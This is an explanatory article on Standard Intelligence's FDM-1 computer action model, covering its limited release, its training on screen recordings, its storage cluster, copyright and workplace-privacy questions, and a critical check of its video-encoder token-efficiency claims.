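# FDM-1, Standard Intelligence's computer action model trained on screen recordings

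## What FDM-1 is and how it was released

FDM-1 is an AI model that operates a computer through the screen, keyboard and mouse, as a person does. It receives video of the screen at thirty frames per second and outputs the next key press or mouse movement. Standard Intelligence announced the model on 23 February 2026 in *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, a long illustrated post on its website. "Computer action model" is the company's term for a model that outputs keyboard and mouse events, whereas a language model outputs text.

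Standard Intelligence is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. It is based in San Francisco and had six people in April 2026. According to *Standard Intelligence*, an essay by Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors, the founders Galen Mead and Devansh Pandey met as teenagers in 2022 at a fellowship for high-school students interested in AI alignment. Both later left university to work on the company.

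The post opens with the claim that FDM-1 can explore complex websites, carry out sequences of steps in computer-aided design (CAD) software and drive a real car, all at thirty frames per second. A video accompanies each claim. In the CAD video, the model makes a gear in Blender, a 3D modelling program, by pulling faces out of a polygon. In another, it steers a car in San Francisco with the arrow keys. In the third, it clicks through a mock banking app, trying to reach as many different states as possible, until it finds a bug.

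Standard Intelligence also claimed that FDM-1 "consistently improves with scale" and that no earlier model had the long-context training needed to become a coworker in CAD, finance and engineering. Charts from the company's internal tests provide some support for the first claim. The second is closer to a forecast, since no test in the post covers finance.

### What the company made public

The public could not use FDM-1, although several websites describe it as "released". Standard Intelligence published text, diagrams, charts and demonstration videos, but not the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run it), an API through which outside programmers could send it work, or a technical paper. It also did not give the parameter count, the usual measure of a model's size.

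In *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a team member who gave his name as Neel introduced the work as a "preview". Asked whether the company would sell access, he said it planned to scale up the model over the next couple of months and then "hopefully" open an API or license it.

Standard Intelligence appears not to have published weights, an API, a paper or a parameter count since then. In April 2026, its *A Brief Fundraising Update* referred to "early results with FDM-1" but did not mention access. In June, its home page still listed only three pieces of work: the FDM-1 post, an account of how the team built its data storage, and an earlier speech model.

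Standard Intelligence released its speech model, *Hertz-dev*, quite differently from FDM-1. *Hertz-dev* comes with code and downloadable weights, and its documentation gives the model's size (8.5 billion parameters) and the amount of training audio (20 million hours). The company reported a delay of 120 milliseconds on a particular consumer graphics card, which anyone with that card can check, whereas nobody outside the company can check any figure about FDM-1.

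The post is nonetheless fairly open about method. It describes how the team encoded mouse movements, what kind of network labels the recordings and how the testing machines work, in enough detail that one Hacker News reader asked why the company was giving it away. A group that wanted to repeat the work would still lack the recordings, and wouldn't know the model's size or how much computing power went into training. It also wouldn't know how much video to use, because the company says only that it trained FDM-1 on "a portion" of its 11 million hours of recordings.

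Nearly all the evidence about FDM-1 therefore comes from the people who built it. Besides publishing the post, the team answered questions on Hacker News, and Pandey gave an interview that TBPN Digest's *Standard Intelligence trains computer-use models on 30fps screen capture* (2026) summarised the day after the announcement. Press coverage has added no tests. SiliconANGLE's *Standard Intelligence raises $75M to develop efficient computer use models* (2026) repeated the company's demonstrations and figures, but wrongly says that the labelling network produces explanations of screenshots. The network actually infers which keys and mouse movements a person used. AI Tools Atlas' *FDM-1*, an entry in a software directory, wrongly says that the model predicts future video frames, when it predicts actions. The demonstration videos are evidence that the model did each task at least once, but they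 don't show how many attempts came before.

### How a screenshot agent works

Standard Intelligence presented FDM-1 as a break with the usual way of building computer-using agents, which starts from a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. Such a model takes in and produces tokens, which are small units of data such as a short word, a fragment of a longer one or a piece of an image. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large and general body of data, then fine-tune it with a shorter round of training on data for one kind of work. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes agents made this way from Qwen3.5, an existing vision-language model. Fine-tuning the version with 9 billion parameters took about four days on 32 graphics processors.

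The finished agent works in a loop:

1. A program takes a screenshot and passes it to the model, along with the user's instruction and a record of the steps so far.
2. The model writes a short piece of reasoning, then an action, such as a click at a certain pixel position.
3. The program carries out the action, gives the application time to respond and takes a new screenshot.
4. The cycle repeats until the model declares the task finished or reaches a limit.

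In one Fara-1.5 training example, the instruction is to increase a quantity by one. The reasoning is that the model needs to click the plus icon, and the action is a click at the icon's coordinates. The agent keeps the whole written history of a task but only the three most recent screenshots.

*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how fast these agents work, puts the usual wait between issuing an action and receiving the next image at roughly two to three seconds, not counting the model's own computing time. A screen recording at thirty frames per second would contain 60 to 90 frames over that wait, but the agent gets only one image, at the end.

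Faster screenshots can make an agent slower. When Aggarwal and colleagues cut the wait to under 30 milliseconds, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting went from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds per task. In one case, the agent opened a "Save As" dialog but received a screenshot taken before the dialog appeared. It requested another 5.8 seconds later, which showed the dialog. An agent cannot tell from a single screenshot whether an application ignored a click or is still responding.

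Agents can also save time by issuing several actions in one reply. In the same study, limiting GPT-6 Astra at a high reasoning setting to one action per reply raised its average task time from 127 to 183 seconds and left its score unchanged. However, an agent that issues several actions at once gets no new image between them, which matters a good deal when the right movement depends on what the screen does in the meantime. It hardly matters when the agent fills in a form, because the boxes stay where they are.

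### Sliders, 3D objects and continuous video

Dragging a slider is a simple case. A screenshot agent usually does it with one command that gives the start and end positions of the drag. *DragOn* (Bout, Langevin and Riochet, 2026) tests this by giving a model one screenshot and asking for both positions. Every frontier model tested scored below 30% across four kinds of drag, including sliders. In principle, though, one image can be enough. If a volume slider runs from 0 to 100 and its handle is at 20, setting it to 70 means moving the handle by half the length of the track.

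The calculation fails when the target only appears during the drag. Someone who drags a video's progress bar to find a scene has to watch the picture while moving the mouse. *ShowUI-π* (Hu, Lin and Shou, 2025) argues that such drags, as well as rotations, need continuous observation and small corrections, which an agent that predicts separate clicks cannot make.

Orbiting a 3D object is harder still. In a modelling program, dragging the mouse across the view swings the camera around the object. The screen usually doesn't show how far a given movement will turn it, so people move a little and correct. *Learn from Move* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of problem. In one task, moving the mouse horizontally by a distance Δx rotates part of an image by an angle Δθ = kΔx, where k is hidden and changes in size and sign from one round to the next. k can be calculated from one trial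 movement, but not from the first screenshot. If moving 40 pixels to the right rotates that part of the image by 10 degrees, k is 0.25 degrees per pixel, and a remaining 50 degrees needs another 200 pixels.

Lu and colleagues then trained an agent with separate commands for moving the mouse, pressing the button and releasing it, and gave it a new screenshot after every command. It succeeded in 50.0% of rounds across six tasks, compared with 19.6% for a version of the agent that had to issue each click or drag as a single command. Rotation remained difficult even after further training, with success rates of only 27.3% in one version of the task and 11.3% in the other.

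These results partly support Standard Intelligence's argument. The company holds that agents built on vision-language models cannot capture activities such as scrolling, 3D modelling and gameplay. In the experiments, agents did badly when they had to commit to a whole drag in advance. But a screenshot agent could learn to probe and correct if it received images often enough, so the obstacle is at least partly the image rate. A slow cycle of screenshots and actions still doesn't work when the screen keeps changing by itself, as it does in a video game or while driving. None of these studies tested FDM-1.

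FDM-1 runs at a fixed video frame rate. At thirty frames per second, it receives a new image about every 33 milliseconds. It can move the mouse by a few pixels, receive a frame showing the result and choose the next small movement accordingly, without writing any reasoning in between. At that rate, it can adjust a two-second drag about sixty times.

All those frames have to fit into the model's context window, the number of tokens it can take into account at once. One hour of video at this rate has 108,000 frames, far too many to fit if each uses as many tokens as a screenshot normally does. The whole design therefore depends on how much the video encoder, the network that turns frames into tokens, can compress them. Standard Intelligence reports that it fits nearly two hours of video into one million tokens.

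Standard Intelligence did not build FDM-1 on a language model, so it lacks what a screenshot agent's underlying model has learned from text. At the time of the announcement, the company also had not yet trained it to follow written instructions, which screenshot agents accept. When a Hacker News reader asked whether one could prompt the model or whether it only continued what the user was doing, Neel replied that instruction tuning was planned. For the CAD demonstration, the team used a "few-shot prompt", which normally means placing a few worked examples in the model's context, and gave the model checkpoints at each step.

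### The training recipe in outline

FDM-1 is based on behaviour cloning, which trains a model to reproduce the actions people took in recorded situations. This requires both the recordings and the actions, but ordinary screen videos on the internet don't include the actions. For example, a video may show a letter appearing in a document, but the file doesn't record which key was pressed.

Standard Intelligence got around this in three stages. It first trained a labelling network, the inverse dynamics model, on 40,000 hours of screen recordings for which contractors had supplied the actual key presses and mouse movements. That network then inferred the missing actions in the company's collection of 11 million hours of video. Finally, the company trained FDM-1 on the labelled video to predict each action from the frames and actions before it.

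The last stage is FDM-1's pretraining. For the driving demonstration, the company also fine-tuned the model on data from Neel, who drove the car with arrow keys for about 45 minutes. FDM stands for "forward dynamics model". The name is confusing because FDM-1 predicts what the person at the computer will do next, while researchers generally use the term for a model that predicts what an environment will do next.

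Behaviour cloning also means that the model learns from people's mistakes on screen. In the interview that TBPN Digest summarised, Pandey argued that this is an advantage, because screen recordings show people noticing and fixing their errors, which finished text rarely does, and the model learns to correct itself. But FDM-1 also learns from the labelling network's mistakes. For the internet video, it trains on the actions that network inferred, so it learns from a wrongly inferred key press as if a person had typed it.

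## The screen recordings it learned from

FDM-1's training data came from two collections of screen recordings. One has 40,000 hours with logged input, and the other has 11 million hours of internet video without it, 275 times as much.

### Where the two collections came from

Standard Intelligence describes the smaller collection as contractor data, though its own employees seem to have contributed too. According to TBPN Digest, both groups ran an app that recorded the screen and logged each keystroke and mouse movement, so nobody had to label the video afterwards. Twenty people working full time, at 2,000 hours a year each, would take a year to record the 40,000 hours. The company has not disclosed how many people took part, which programs they used or what it paid them.

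Contractor data is expensive to expand because each extra hour of recording takes an hour of someone's time. In the company's early tests, models trained on contractor data ran out of new recordings and began repeating old ones, which is why their line on the company's charts stops early.

The larger collection consists of 11 million hours of computer-use videos that anyone can watch online. The company gives film editing, coding livestreams and video game playthroughs as examples. Played end to end, the videos would last about 1,250 years.

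The mix of recordings depends on what people choose to film. On Hacker News, Neel of Standard Intelligence wrote that there are many video tutorials for complex design programs such as Blender, Onshape and Fusion 360 and less footage of people idly browsing, though at this scale the model still sees a substantial amount of browsing. Footage of office work is probably scarcer, because people who reconcile a company's invoices rarely have good reason to publish a recording of it and may not be allowed to. This matters because Standard Intelligence wants its model to become a coworker in finance.

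Pandey argues that screen recordings teach a model to correct its errors. This also depends on the kind of video, because livestreams keep mistakes in, while tutorial makers can edit them out.

### How much of the video FDM-1 trained on

Standard Intelligence trained FDM-1 on only part of its 11-million-hour video dataset and has not disclosed how much. The line under the announcement's headline says that the team trained a model "on our 11-million-hour video dataset", which can easily be read to mean all of it.

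Neel's comment that the labelling network labelled "all 11 million hours" does not contradict this, because the company could have labelled everything and then trained FDM-1 on part of it. Eleven million hours is therefore an upper limit, and a training cost estimate based on it will be too high by an unknown amount.

The investor Sequoia Capital calls the collection the largest in the industry. That may be true, but Sequoia offers no comparison, and companies that gather such data privately have little reason to publish how much they hold.

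### Thirty petabytes of used hard drives

Standard Intelligence's *How to Rack 30 Petabytes of Storage* puts the text needed to train Llama 405B, Meta's large language model, at about 60 terabytes. The company estimated that its own video would need 500 times as much space, or 30 petabytes (30,000 terabytes). Renting that much cloud storage would have been very expensive, so the company built a storage cluster in a data centre a couple of blocks from its San Francisco office.

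The cluster has 2,400 hard drives, mostly second-hand 12-terabyte models from corporate data centres. The company spent $426,500 up front, including $300,000 on the drives. Friends helped install them over a weekend in return for food and engraved hard drives. The program that decides which drive each file goes to is 200 lines long.

Running the cluster costs $17,500 a month, of which $10,000 pays for electricity, space and cooling and $7,500 for a fast internet connection. Spreading the up-front cost over three years adds about $12,000 a month, for a total of about $29,500.

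The company estimated that Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, would charge $1.13 million a month, about 38 times as much as the cluster costs. That comparison somewhat overstates the saving because it uses Amazon's public prices, which large customers can often negotiate down, and includes $500,000 for moving data out of Amazon's cloud. The transfer fee assumes that the team would read the entire collection once every three months. Storage alone would cost $630,000 a month, about 21 times as much as the cluster, which may explain why Sequoia Capital puts the saving at roughly 20 times.

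Cloudflare, another provider, is a fairer comparison. It gave the team discounted price estimates of $270,000 a month, with no fee for moving data out. The cluster is still about nine times cheaper, before counting the company's staff time.

Part of the saving comes from accepting that some files will be lost. Cloud providers store extra data so that they can recover a customer's files when a drive fails. Standard Intelligence decided it didn't need this protection, because it could lose any 5% of its pretraining data "with minimal impact". A model learns patterns that recur across many videos, so losing any one video makes little difference. If one of the 2,400 drives fails, the company loses about 0.04% of the collection.

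This reasoning does not apply to the contractor recordings, because there are far fewer of them and the labels on all the other video depend on them. The company has not said whether it keeps the contractor recordings on the same cluster.

### Ninety million hours or eleven million

The team wrote that it built the 30-petabyte cluster to hold 90 million hours of video, about eight times the 11 million hours in the FDM-1 announcement. Fitting 90 million hours into that space allows about 333 megabytes per hour. This is low for video, but screen recordings compress well because most of the picture stays the same from one frame to the next. At that rate, the 11 million hours would take up about 3.7 petabytes.

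Standard Intelligence has not explained how the two figures are related. The company may have meant the cluster to hold 90 million hours eventually, and had collected 11 million by February 2026. It may instead have collected far more video and kept only the recordings that suited its purpose. Or the recordings may be larger than planned. At 2.7 gigabytes per hour, which is ordinary for high-definition video, 11 million hours would fill all 30 petabytes.

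Standard Intelligence says in a footnote to the FDM-1 announcement that it has about 1.25 trillion tokens of transcripts. If these are transcripts of speech, an hour of continuous talking would produce roughly 12,000 tokens, so the whole set would require about 100 million hours of video. That is close to the larger figure and far more than 11 million hours. It is much weaker evidence for the larger figure if the transcripts include text read from the screen, which the company also used to test its video encoder.

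### How the collections compare with open datasets

Standard Intelligence argued in its FDM-1 announcement that there was far too little public data to train a general computer-using model. It said the largest open dataset amounted to less than 20 hours of video at thirty frames per second, but didn't name the dataset. It probably meant ScaleCUA, for which *CUA-Suite* (Nayak, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure.

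ScaleCUA contains 2 million screenshots and no video. The figure in hours comes from counting each screenshot as one frame of video at 30 frames per second, which gives 18.5 hours. This makes the dataset look smaller than it is, because datasets for screenshot agents usually save an image when the user does something, while most frames of a video show nothing new. But ScaleCUA lacks the motion between actions, which Standard Intelligence wanted.

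The claim also seems to have overlooked some actual video. Four months before the announcement, *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a system for extracting training data from screen recordings, had used 154 hours of clips with logged input to train its own labelling model. Standard Intelligence cites this work in its post. The clips came from *OpenCUA* (2025), a project that recorded people using their desktop computers with as few restrictions as possible. It isn't clear, though, whether outsiders could download the original video or only the screenshots and actions taken from it.

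Larger open datasets appeared within weeks. In March 2026, Nayak and colleagues published 55 hours of continuous video, at thirty frames per second, of people carrying out about 10,000 tasks in 87 desktop programs. Every click, drag, scroll and keystroke is logged to the millisecond. They also argue that continuous video is what computer-using agents have been missing, but they cite the FDM-1 announcement for this, so it isn't independent support for the company's view.

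The company Markov AI released a much bigger collection in the same month. *An AI That Learns to Use a Computer* (okdalto, 2026) describes a dataset of 48,478 videos lasting about 12,300 hours in total. They show work in AutoCAD, Blender, Excel, Photoshop, Salesforce and the code editor VS Code. *Massive Open-Source Dataset of Computer Screen Recordings Released to Train AI Agents* (gentic.news, 2026) reports that the licence allows anyone to reuse the videos if they give credit. The article appeared on 14 March, less than three weeks after Standard Intelligence made its claim.

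Open recordings with precisely logged input are still scarce. *Cursor Streams* (McNally, 2026) combined three public datasets, including the one from Nayak and colleagues, for a total of 156 hours. The contractor collection behind FDM-1 is more than 250 times as large, and the company's internet collection is about 900 times the size of Markov AI's. Standard Intelligence understated how much open data was available, but its lead over that data remained large even after the March releases.

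### Permission and copyright

Standard Intelligence has not named the websites its videos came from or explained how it filtered the videos. It also hasn't said whether it asked the people who made them for permission, obtained licences or removed personal information. TBPN Digest describes the videos as "publicly available", which means only that anyone could watch them. Academic groups also collect public screen recordings, as in *VideoAgentTrek*.

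The law on such copying is partly unsettled. In the United States, copying a protected work without permission is lawful if it counts as fair use, which courts judge case by case. In June 2025, two federal judges in California applied this test to AI training on books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training on books the company had bought was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had not shown that the training harmed the market for their books. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many other circumstances.

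How a company obtains copies of online videos can be a legal problem in itself. YouTube's terms forbid downloading without permission, and US copyright law separately bans bypassing technical locks on protected works. In January 2026, several YouTube creators sued Snap, the company behind Snapchat, partly on that ground, after bringing similar cases against Nvidia, Meta and ByteDance. Standard Intelligence could face a similar claim if it downloaded its videos from YouTube. European Union copyright law is more permissive in one respect, allowing copying for data mining if the copier has lawful access and the owner has not opted out.

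A screen recording can also have several owners. A game playthrough, for example, contains work by both the player who recorded it and the studio that made the game.

### Privacy and the recording of employees

A screen recording may show things its maker never meant to publish, such as a message from a colleague that pops up during a coding livestream. Standard Intelligence described its training data as "relatively non-sensitive", so it gave the servers in its cluster public internet addresses, blocked the connections it wasn't using and relied on what it called basic security for access to the files. It acknowledged that this would not have been acceptable for customer data. The approach is easier to defend for videos that are already online than for recordings of contractors at work.

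Other companies are looking for similar data inside workplaces. RTÉ attributes this to a shortage of training material, since the big AI companies have already used most of the text on the public internet. OpenAI has reportedly asked contractors to upload documents, spreadsheets and presentations from their past and current jobs. Fortune's *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI* (2026) adds that the contractors were told to remove confidential material. Such files show the result of the work, but not the clicks and keystrokes that produced it.

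In April 2026, Meta began recording mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and screenshots on the work computers of its US staff, under a programme called the Model Capability Initiative. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company's models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers. The programme would supply recordings of ordinary office work paired with the actual mouse and keyboard input, which public video mostly lacks.

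Employees objected. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) says that Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told one of them there was no way to opt out on a work laptop. More than 1,500 people had signed a petition by early June. *'We have heard your concerns'* (Hale, 2026) reports that Meta then let staff request pauses of half an hour at a time. They could also ask for a permanent exemption, though approval was not guaranteed.

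Later that month, Meta discovered that data from the programme was open to other employees. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* quotes an internal notice that 45,000 database tables had been exposed. According to documents its reporters saw, these included private conversations and information about staff performance. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data. It paused the programme on 22 June while it investigated, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026).

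The programme was still suspended on 11 September, when the petition had more than 1,800 signatures. Token Runner had found no later change when it published its account at the end of October. Meta has said taking part will be optional if recording resumes. Reports conflict on whether Meta had already trained any model on the data.

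## How the video encoder fits long recordings into few tokens

At thirty frames per second, 11 million hours of video contain about 1.2 trillion frames. A full-HD frame (1,920 by 1,080 pixels) has about two million pixels, too many for a model to process individually over hours of video. The fewer tokens the video encoder uses per frame, the more video fits into FDM-1's context window and the less training costs.

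Most vision-language models divide an image into a grid of small squares and produce roughly one token per square. *Visual Token Routing* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) reports 2,040 tokens for a full-HD screenshot in Qwen3.5, the model underlying Fara-1.5. The count depends on the image's size, not its content, so an empty desktop takes up as much of the context window as a page of small print.

### Why screen recordings are hard to compress

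Standard Intelligence argues that real-world video and ordinary text each carry information at a fairly steady rate, but screen recordings do not. When a cursor moves across a blank desktop, only its position changes from frame to frame, while scrolling through a document may reveal hundreds of new words every second. An encoder that uses the same number of tokens for both either wastes most of them on the cursor movement or loses words from the document.

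The number of tokens available for a page of text varies widely with how long the page is on screen. A page of 3,000 characters takes roughly 750 tokens as text. FDM-1's encoder uses about 170 tokens per second of video on average, so if someone reads the page for 30 seconds, the encoder uses about 5,000 tokens, which is plenty. If the same person scrolls past five such pages in five seconds, it uses about 830 tokens for pages that would take about 3,750 as text.

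The shortage may be less severe than it appears from those numbers, because an image token can hold more information than a text token. A text token is one entry from a fixed vocabulary, while an image token is usually a long list of numbers (2,048 in the Qwen3.5 model that Aggarwal and Welleck used). Standard Intelligence has not disclosed how many numbers its encoder uses per token.

The simplest way to save tokens is to shrink the picture. *A2Z GameSpec-Bench* (2026), a test of how well coding agents build video games from written designs, uses a model to judge recordings of the finished games. Shrinking the frames to 640 pixels wide cut each one from about 4,700 tokens to 500 and hardly changed the scores, which had a 0.967 correlation with the full-size scores. At 480 pixels, the word "space" on the screen broke into fragments that were hard to read. A judge can often follow a game without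 reading every word, but an agent entering figures in a spreadsheet has to get each digit right.

Other uniform methods, such as averaging neighbouring parts of the image, have a similar weakness. They ignore what the video contains, so they often remove important information along with redundant tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Compression for Efficient Video Understanding through Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

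### The training objective and V-JEPA

Standard Intelligence says it avoided this trade-off by training its encoder on a "masked compression objective". Masking means hiding part of the input and training a network to predict it from the rest. The hidden part is the correct answer, so any screen recording can be used for training without labels.

The company doesn't say what its encoder hides or predicts. In a footnote, it calls Meta's V-JEPA similar to its own method but "not exactly" the same. Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, describe how V-JEPA learns:

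1. The system takes a clip of 16 frames and cuts it into small blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames deep. Each block is one token.
2. It hides about 90% of the clip on average. The hidden areas stay in the same place throughout, so the network can't fill a gap by copying from the frame before.
3. An encoder turns the visible blocks into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent their content.
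4. A second, smaller network, the predictor, receives those vectors and the positions of the hidden blocks. It predicts a vector for each hidden block.
5. A separate copy of the encoder processes the complete clip and produces the vectors that the predictor should have predicted. Training reduces the difference between the two sets.

Training minimises ‖P(E(x), Δ) − Ē(y)‖₁, the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and target vectors. x is the visible part of the clip, y is the hidden part, and Δ is the position of the hidden part. E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and Ē is the copy of the encoder that supplies the targets.

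If the encoder produced the same vector for every block, the predictor would always be right and the network would learn nothing. To prevent this, Bardes and colleagues don't train Ē directly, but set its weights to a running average of E's earlier weights. The targets therefore change slowly, and training E cannot simply adjust them to make the task easier.

An encoder that predicts vectors also doesn't have to reproduce every pixel. In a video of a tree, it can represent the tree without recording how each leaf moves. Bardes and colleagues trained encoders to predict either vectors or pixels, then kept them fixed and tested them on recognising human actions in Kinetics-400, a standard collection of video clips. Accuracy was 73.7% with vectors and 68.6% with pixels.

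The same freedom could be harmful on a screen. If the hidden area contains an invoice total, the digits may be impossible to infer from what surrounds them, and an encoder trained only to predict what is predictable could learn to leave them out. Standard Intelligence seems to have been aware of this problem, because it tested whether the encoder's output was good enough to reconstruct frames and transcribe text. It also tested the encoder on inferring past actions and predicting future ones.

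V-JEPA does not explain the small number of tokens either. Its blocks give 98 tokens per frame at 224 by 224 pixels and would give about 4,000 at full HD, twice as many as Qwen3.5 uses. Standard Intelligence must therefore have compressed the encoder's output much further, but the announcement doesn't describe how. It also omits the encoder's size, the resolution of the frames it receives and the amount of video used to train it. On Hacker News, the team answered questions about the labelling network and the mouse movements but added nothing about the encoder.

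### From context windows to tokens per frame

Standard Intelligence did publish how much video fits into context windows of three sizes, from which one can work out the number of tokens per frame:

| Context window | Average video duration | Frames at 30 per second | Tokens per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 3 minutes 30 seconds | 6,300 | 5.1 |
| 200,000 tokens | 20 minutes | 36,000 | 5.6 |
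| 1 million tokens | 1 hour 40 minutes | 180,000 | 5.6 |

The slightly lower figure in the first row probably comes from rounding. The "almost 2 hours" at the top of the announcement is 1 hour 40 minutes, loosely rounded up. A full two hours would leave only 4.6 tokens per frame.

The word "average" suggests that the encoder uses more tokens for some recordings than for others, as expected if it avoids the trade-off between detail and compression. In that case, an hour of scrolling through code would fill more of the context window than an hour of mostly still images, and the average would depend on which recordings the company measured. The company doesn't say how much the rate varies or whether the totals include the tokens for key presses and mouse movements, which FDM-1 has to fit into the same window.

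At 5.6 tokens per frame, an hour of video comes to 600,000 tokens and the whole 11-million-hour collection to about 6.6 trillion. One pass through FDM-1's training data would use fewer video tokens than that, because Standard Intelligence trained on only part of the collection. At a million tokens per minute, the rate the company gives for vision-language models, the whole collection would come to 660 trillion tokens. The company says Llama 405B was trained on 60 terabytes of text, or about 15 trillion tokens at four bytes per token. Measured in tokens, the video collection is less than half the size of that text with FDM-1's encoder and about 44 times its size at the vision-language rate.

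### Checking the claims of 50 and 100 times

Standard Intelligence says its encoder is 50 times more token-efficient than the previous state of the art and 100 times more than OpenAI's. The company estimated the token counts for GPT and Gemini from their makers' documentation. Sequoia Capital repeats the 50-times figure in comparing the encoder with "competing approaches", but adds no measurement.

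A million tokens per minute is about 556 per frame, 100 times FDM-1's average. An encoder 50 times less efficient than FDM-1's would use about 278. Gemini models formerly used 258 tokens per video frame, which was probably the basis of the 50-fold claim.

The current figures are close to this only on the high setting. *Media resolution*, a page in Google's developer documentation, gives 280 tokens per video frame on that setting and 70 by default, for both Gemini 3 and Gemini 4. Google recommends the high setting for video in which the model has to read dense text, so it is the better comparison for screen recordings. Against the default, FDM-1's advantage falls to about 13 times.

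To calculate how many tokens an image takes, OpenAI counts the 32-by-32-pixel squares needed to cover it and, for GPT-6 Astra, multiplies the total by 1.2. A full-HD screenshot needs 2,040 squares (60 across and 34 down), which makes 2,448 tokens, about 440 times FDM-1's average. GPT-5.2, which came out before FDM-1, uses the same rule. GPT-5.1 uses an older rule, under which the same screenshot takes 910 tokens, about 164 times FDM-1's average.

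| Model and input | Tokens per frame | Compared with FDM-1 | Video at 30 frames per second in 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDM-1, average | 5.6 | 1 | 100 minutes |
| Gemini 4, video, default setting | 70 | 13 times | 7.9 minutes |
| Gemini 4, video, high setting | 280 | 50 times | 2 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra, full-HD image on low detail | 173 | 31 times | 3.2 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra, image of 960 by 540 pixels | 612 | 110 times | 54 seconds |
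| GPT-6 Astra, full-HD image | 2,448 | 441 times | 14 seconds |

The claim of 100 times is therefore about right for pictures a quarter the size of a full-HD screen, and too low for a full-HD screen at full detail. OpenAI recommends keeping the original detail for computer use. But if Standard Intelligence shrinks its recordings before encoding them, part of the saving comes from the shrinking, which would work for any other model too.

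These ratios also don't measure how much of the picture the encoder preserves. An encoder could reduce every frame to a single token and score five times better on them than FDM-1's while preserving almost nothing. The company has not published a proper test of efficiency, which would give FDM-1 and a vision-language model the same recordings and compare both how many tokens each used and how accurately each could read the text or locate a button.

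### Whether anyone would send thirty frames per second

The figure of a million tokens per minute applies only when a developer sends a vision-language model all thirty frames from every second, which hardly any developers do. Screenshot agents usually receive one image after each action or group of actions, and Gemini's default has usually been to sample one frame per second of video. At that rate and 70 tokens per frame, a million tokens would hold nearly four hours of video without sound, more than twice as much as FDM-1 fits in the same number of tokens. On the high setting, they would hold about one hour.

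For office work, then, the comparison makes screenshot agents look more wasteful than they are. Aggarwal and Welleck calculate that an agent using Qwen3.5 would accumulate just over 200,000 image tokens in a 100-step task if it kept every full-HD screenshot. FDM-1 would use as many for 20 minutes of video. Which needs less context depends on how quickly the screenshot agent works. An agent that discards old screenshots, as Fara-1.5 does, needs much less.

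The comparison is fairer for games, driving and dragging, where the frames between actions matter. Aggarwal and Welleck estimate that one minute of game video takes about 400,000 tokens at 30 frames per second and only 640 by 360 pixels. FDM-1 would use about 10,000 tokens for a minute of average video, one-fortieth as many. So Standard Intelligence's figure for vision-language models is the right order of magnitude when the model has to process every frame.

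Even there, the baseline treats each frame as a new image. Ordinary video formats have long avoided this by storing mainly what changed since the previous frame. A developer feeding continuous video to a vision-language model would probably try something similar before processing thirty full images per second.

### How well the encoder preserves text

Standard Intelligence published only one test result for the encoder itself, on transcribing text. It compared the encoder with a basic vision transformer that took raw frames as input and processed each one as a sequence of square patches. It trained both on the same number of transcription tokens, using a similar amount of computing power. The company reports that its encoder converged about 100 times faster, meaning it needed roughly a hundredth as much of this training to reach similar accuracy.

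This is decent evidence that the masked training taught the encoder something about text on screens, but the baseline was weak. It appears to have started without any such training, so the company's encoder had an advantage before the first transcription example. The company also doesn't say whether the "similar" computing power includes the masked training. The encoder of an established vision-language model, which has already learned to read, would have been a much stronger baseline.

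Faster learning also doesn't show how many mistakes the encoder still makes after training. The company writes that its encoder can read text "with high fidelity", but it gives no error rate for small, low-contrast or moving text, where an average of 5.6 tokens per frame would be most likely to fail. Even a low average error rate could include serious mistakes, since one wrong digit in a bank account number matters more than several wrong letters in a paragraph.

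The demonstrations don't settle this, because making a gear in Blender requires the model to follow shapes and the cursor, and steering a car requires almost no reading. In the driving test, the company used a model with only the encoder's training as a baseline, but its purpose was to measure the benefit of training on internet video.

### Other methods of compressing video

When Standard Intelligence claimed a 50-fold improvement over the state of the art, some published models already used far fewer tokens than Gemini or GPT. VideoChat-Flash, a 2025 research model that answers questions about long videos, gives its language model 16 tokens per frame, less than three times FDM-1's average.

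In *One Token per Highly Selective Frame*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained a version of VideoChat-Flash to cut each frame from 16 tokens to one by dropping tokens at successive layers of the language model. The model always keeps a frame's final tokens, because these can absorb information from the earlier ones. A second step selects the frames most relevant to the user's question. On LVBench, which asks about videos averaging more than an hour, accuracy rose from 42.9% to 46.2%, partly because the model could take in more frames.

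Compared with these models, the claimed lead over the state of the art looks too large, though their task is easier. Someone can answer a question about a film without reading every sign in the background. Zhang and colleagues can also discard frames irrelevant to the question, while FDM-1 has to encode each frame before anyone knows whether it will matter, since a file name that appears briefly may be needed twenty minutes later.

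Aggarwal and Welleck published their method nine months after FDM-1. It is a closer comparison because they designed it for agents that use computers. They added a small network, the router, to the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. For each region of the screen, the router compares the current image with up to ten earlier ones and decides whether to pass that region's token to the language model. The language model receives every tenth image in full.

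They trained the router and the language model together to use as few tokens as possible while still predicting the agent's next action well. To measure how much dropping tokens hurt prediction, they compared the model with one that received every image in full and another that received only the complete views. The training target allowed the model to lose at most 10% of the improvement that full images bring over the complete views alone. The router therefore doesn't keep a fixed number of tokens, and can keep more when more of the screen matters.

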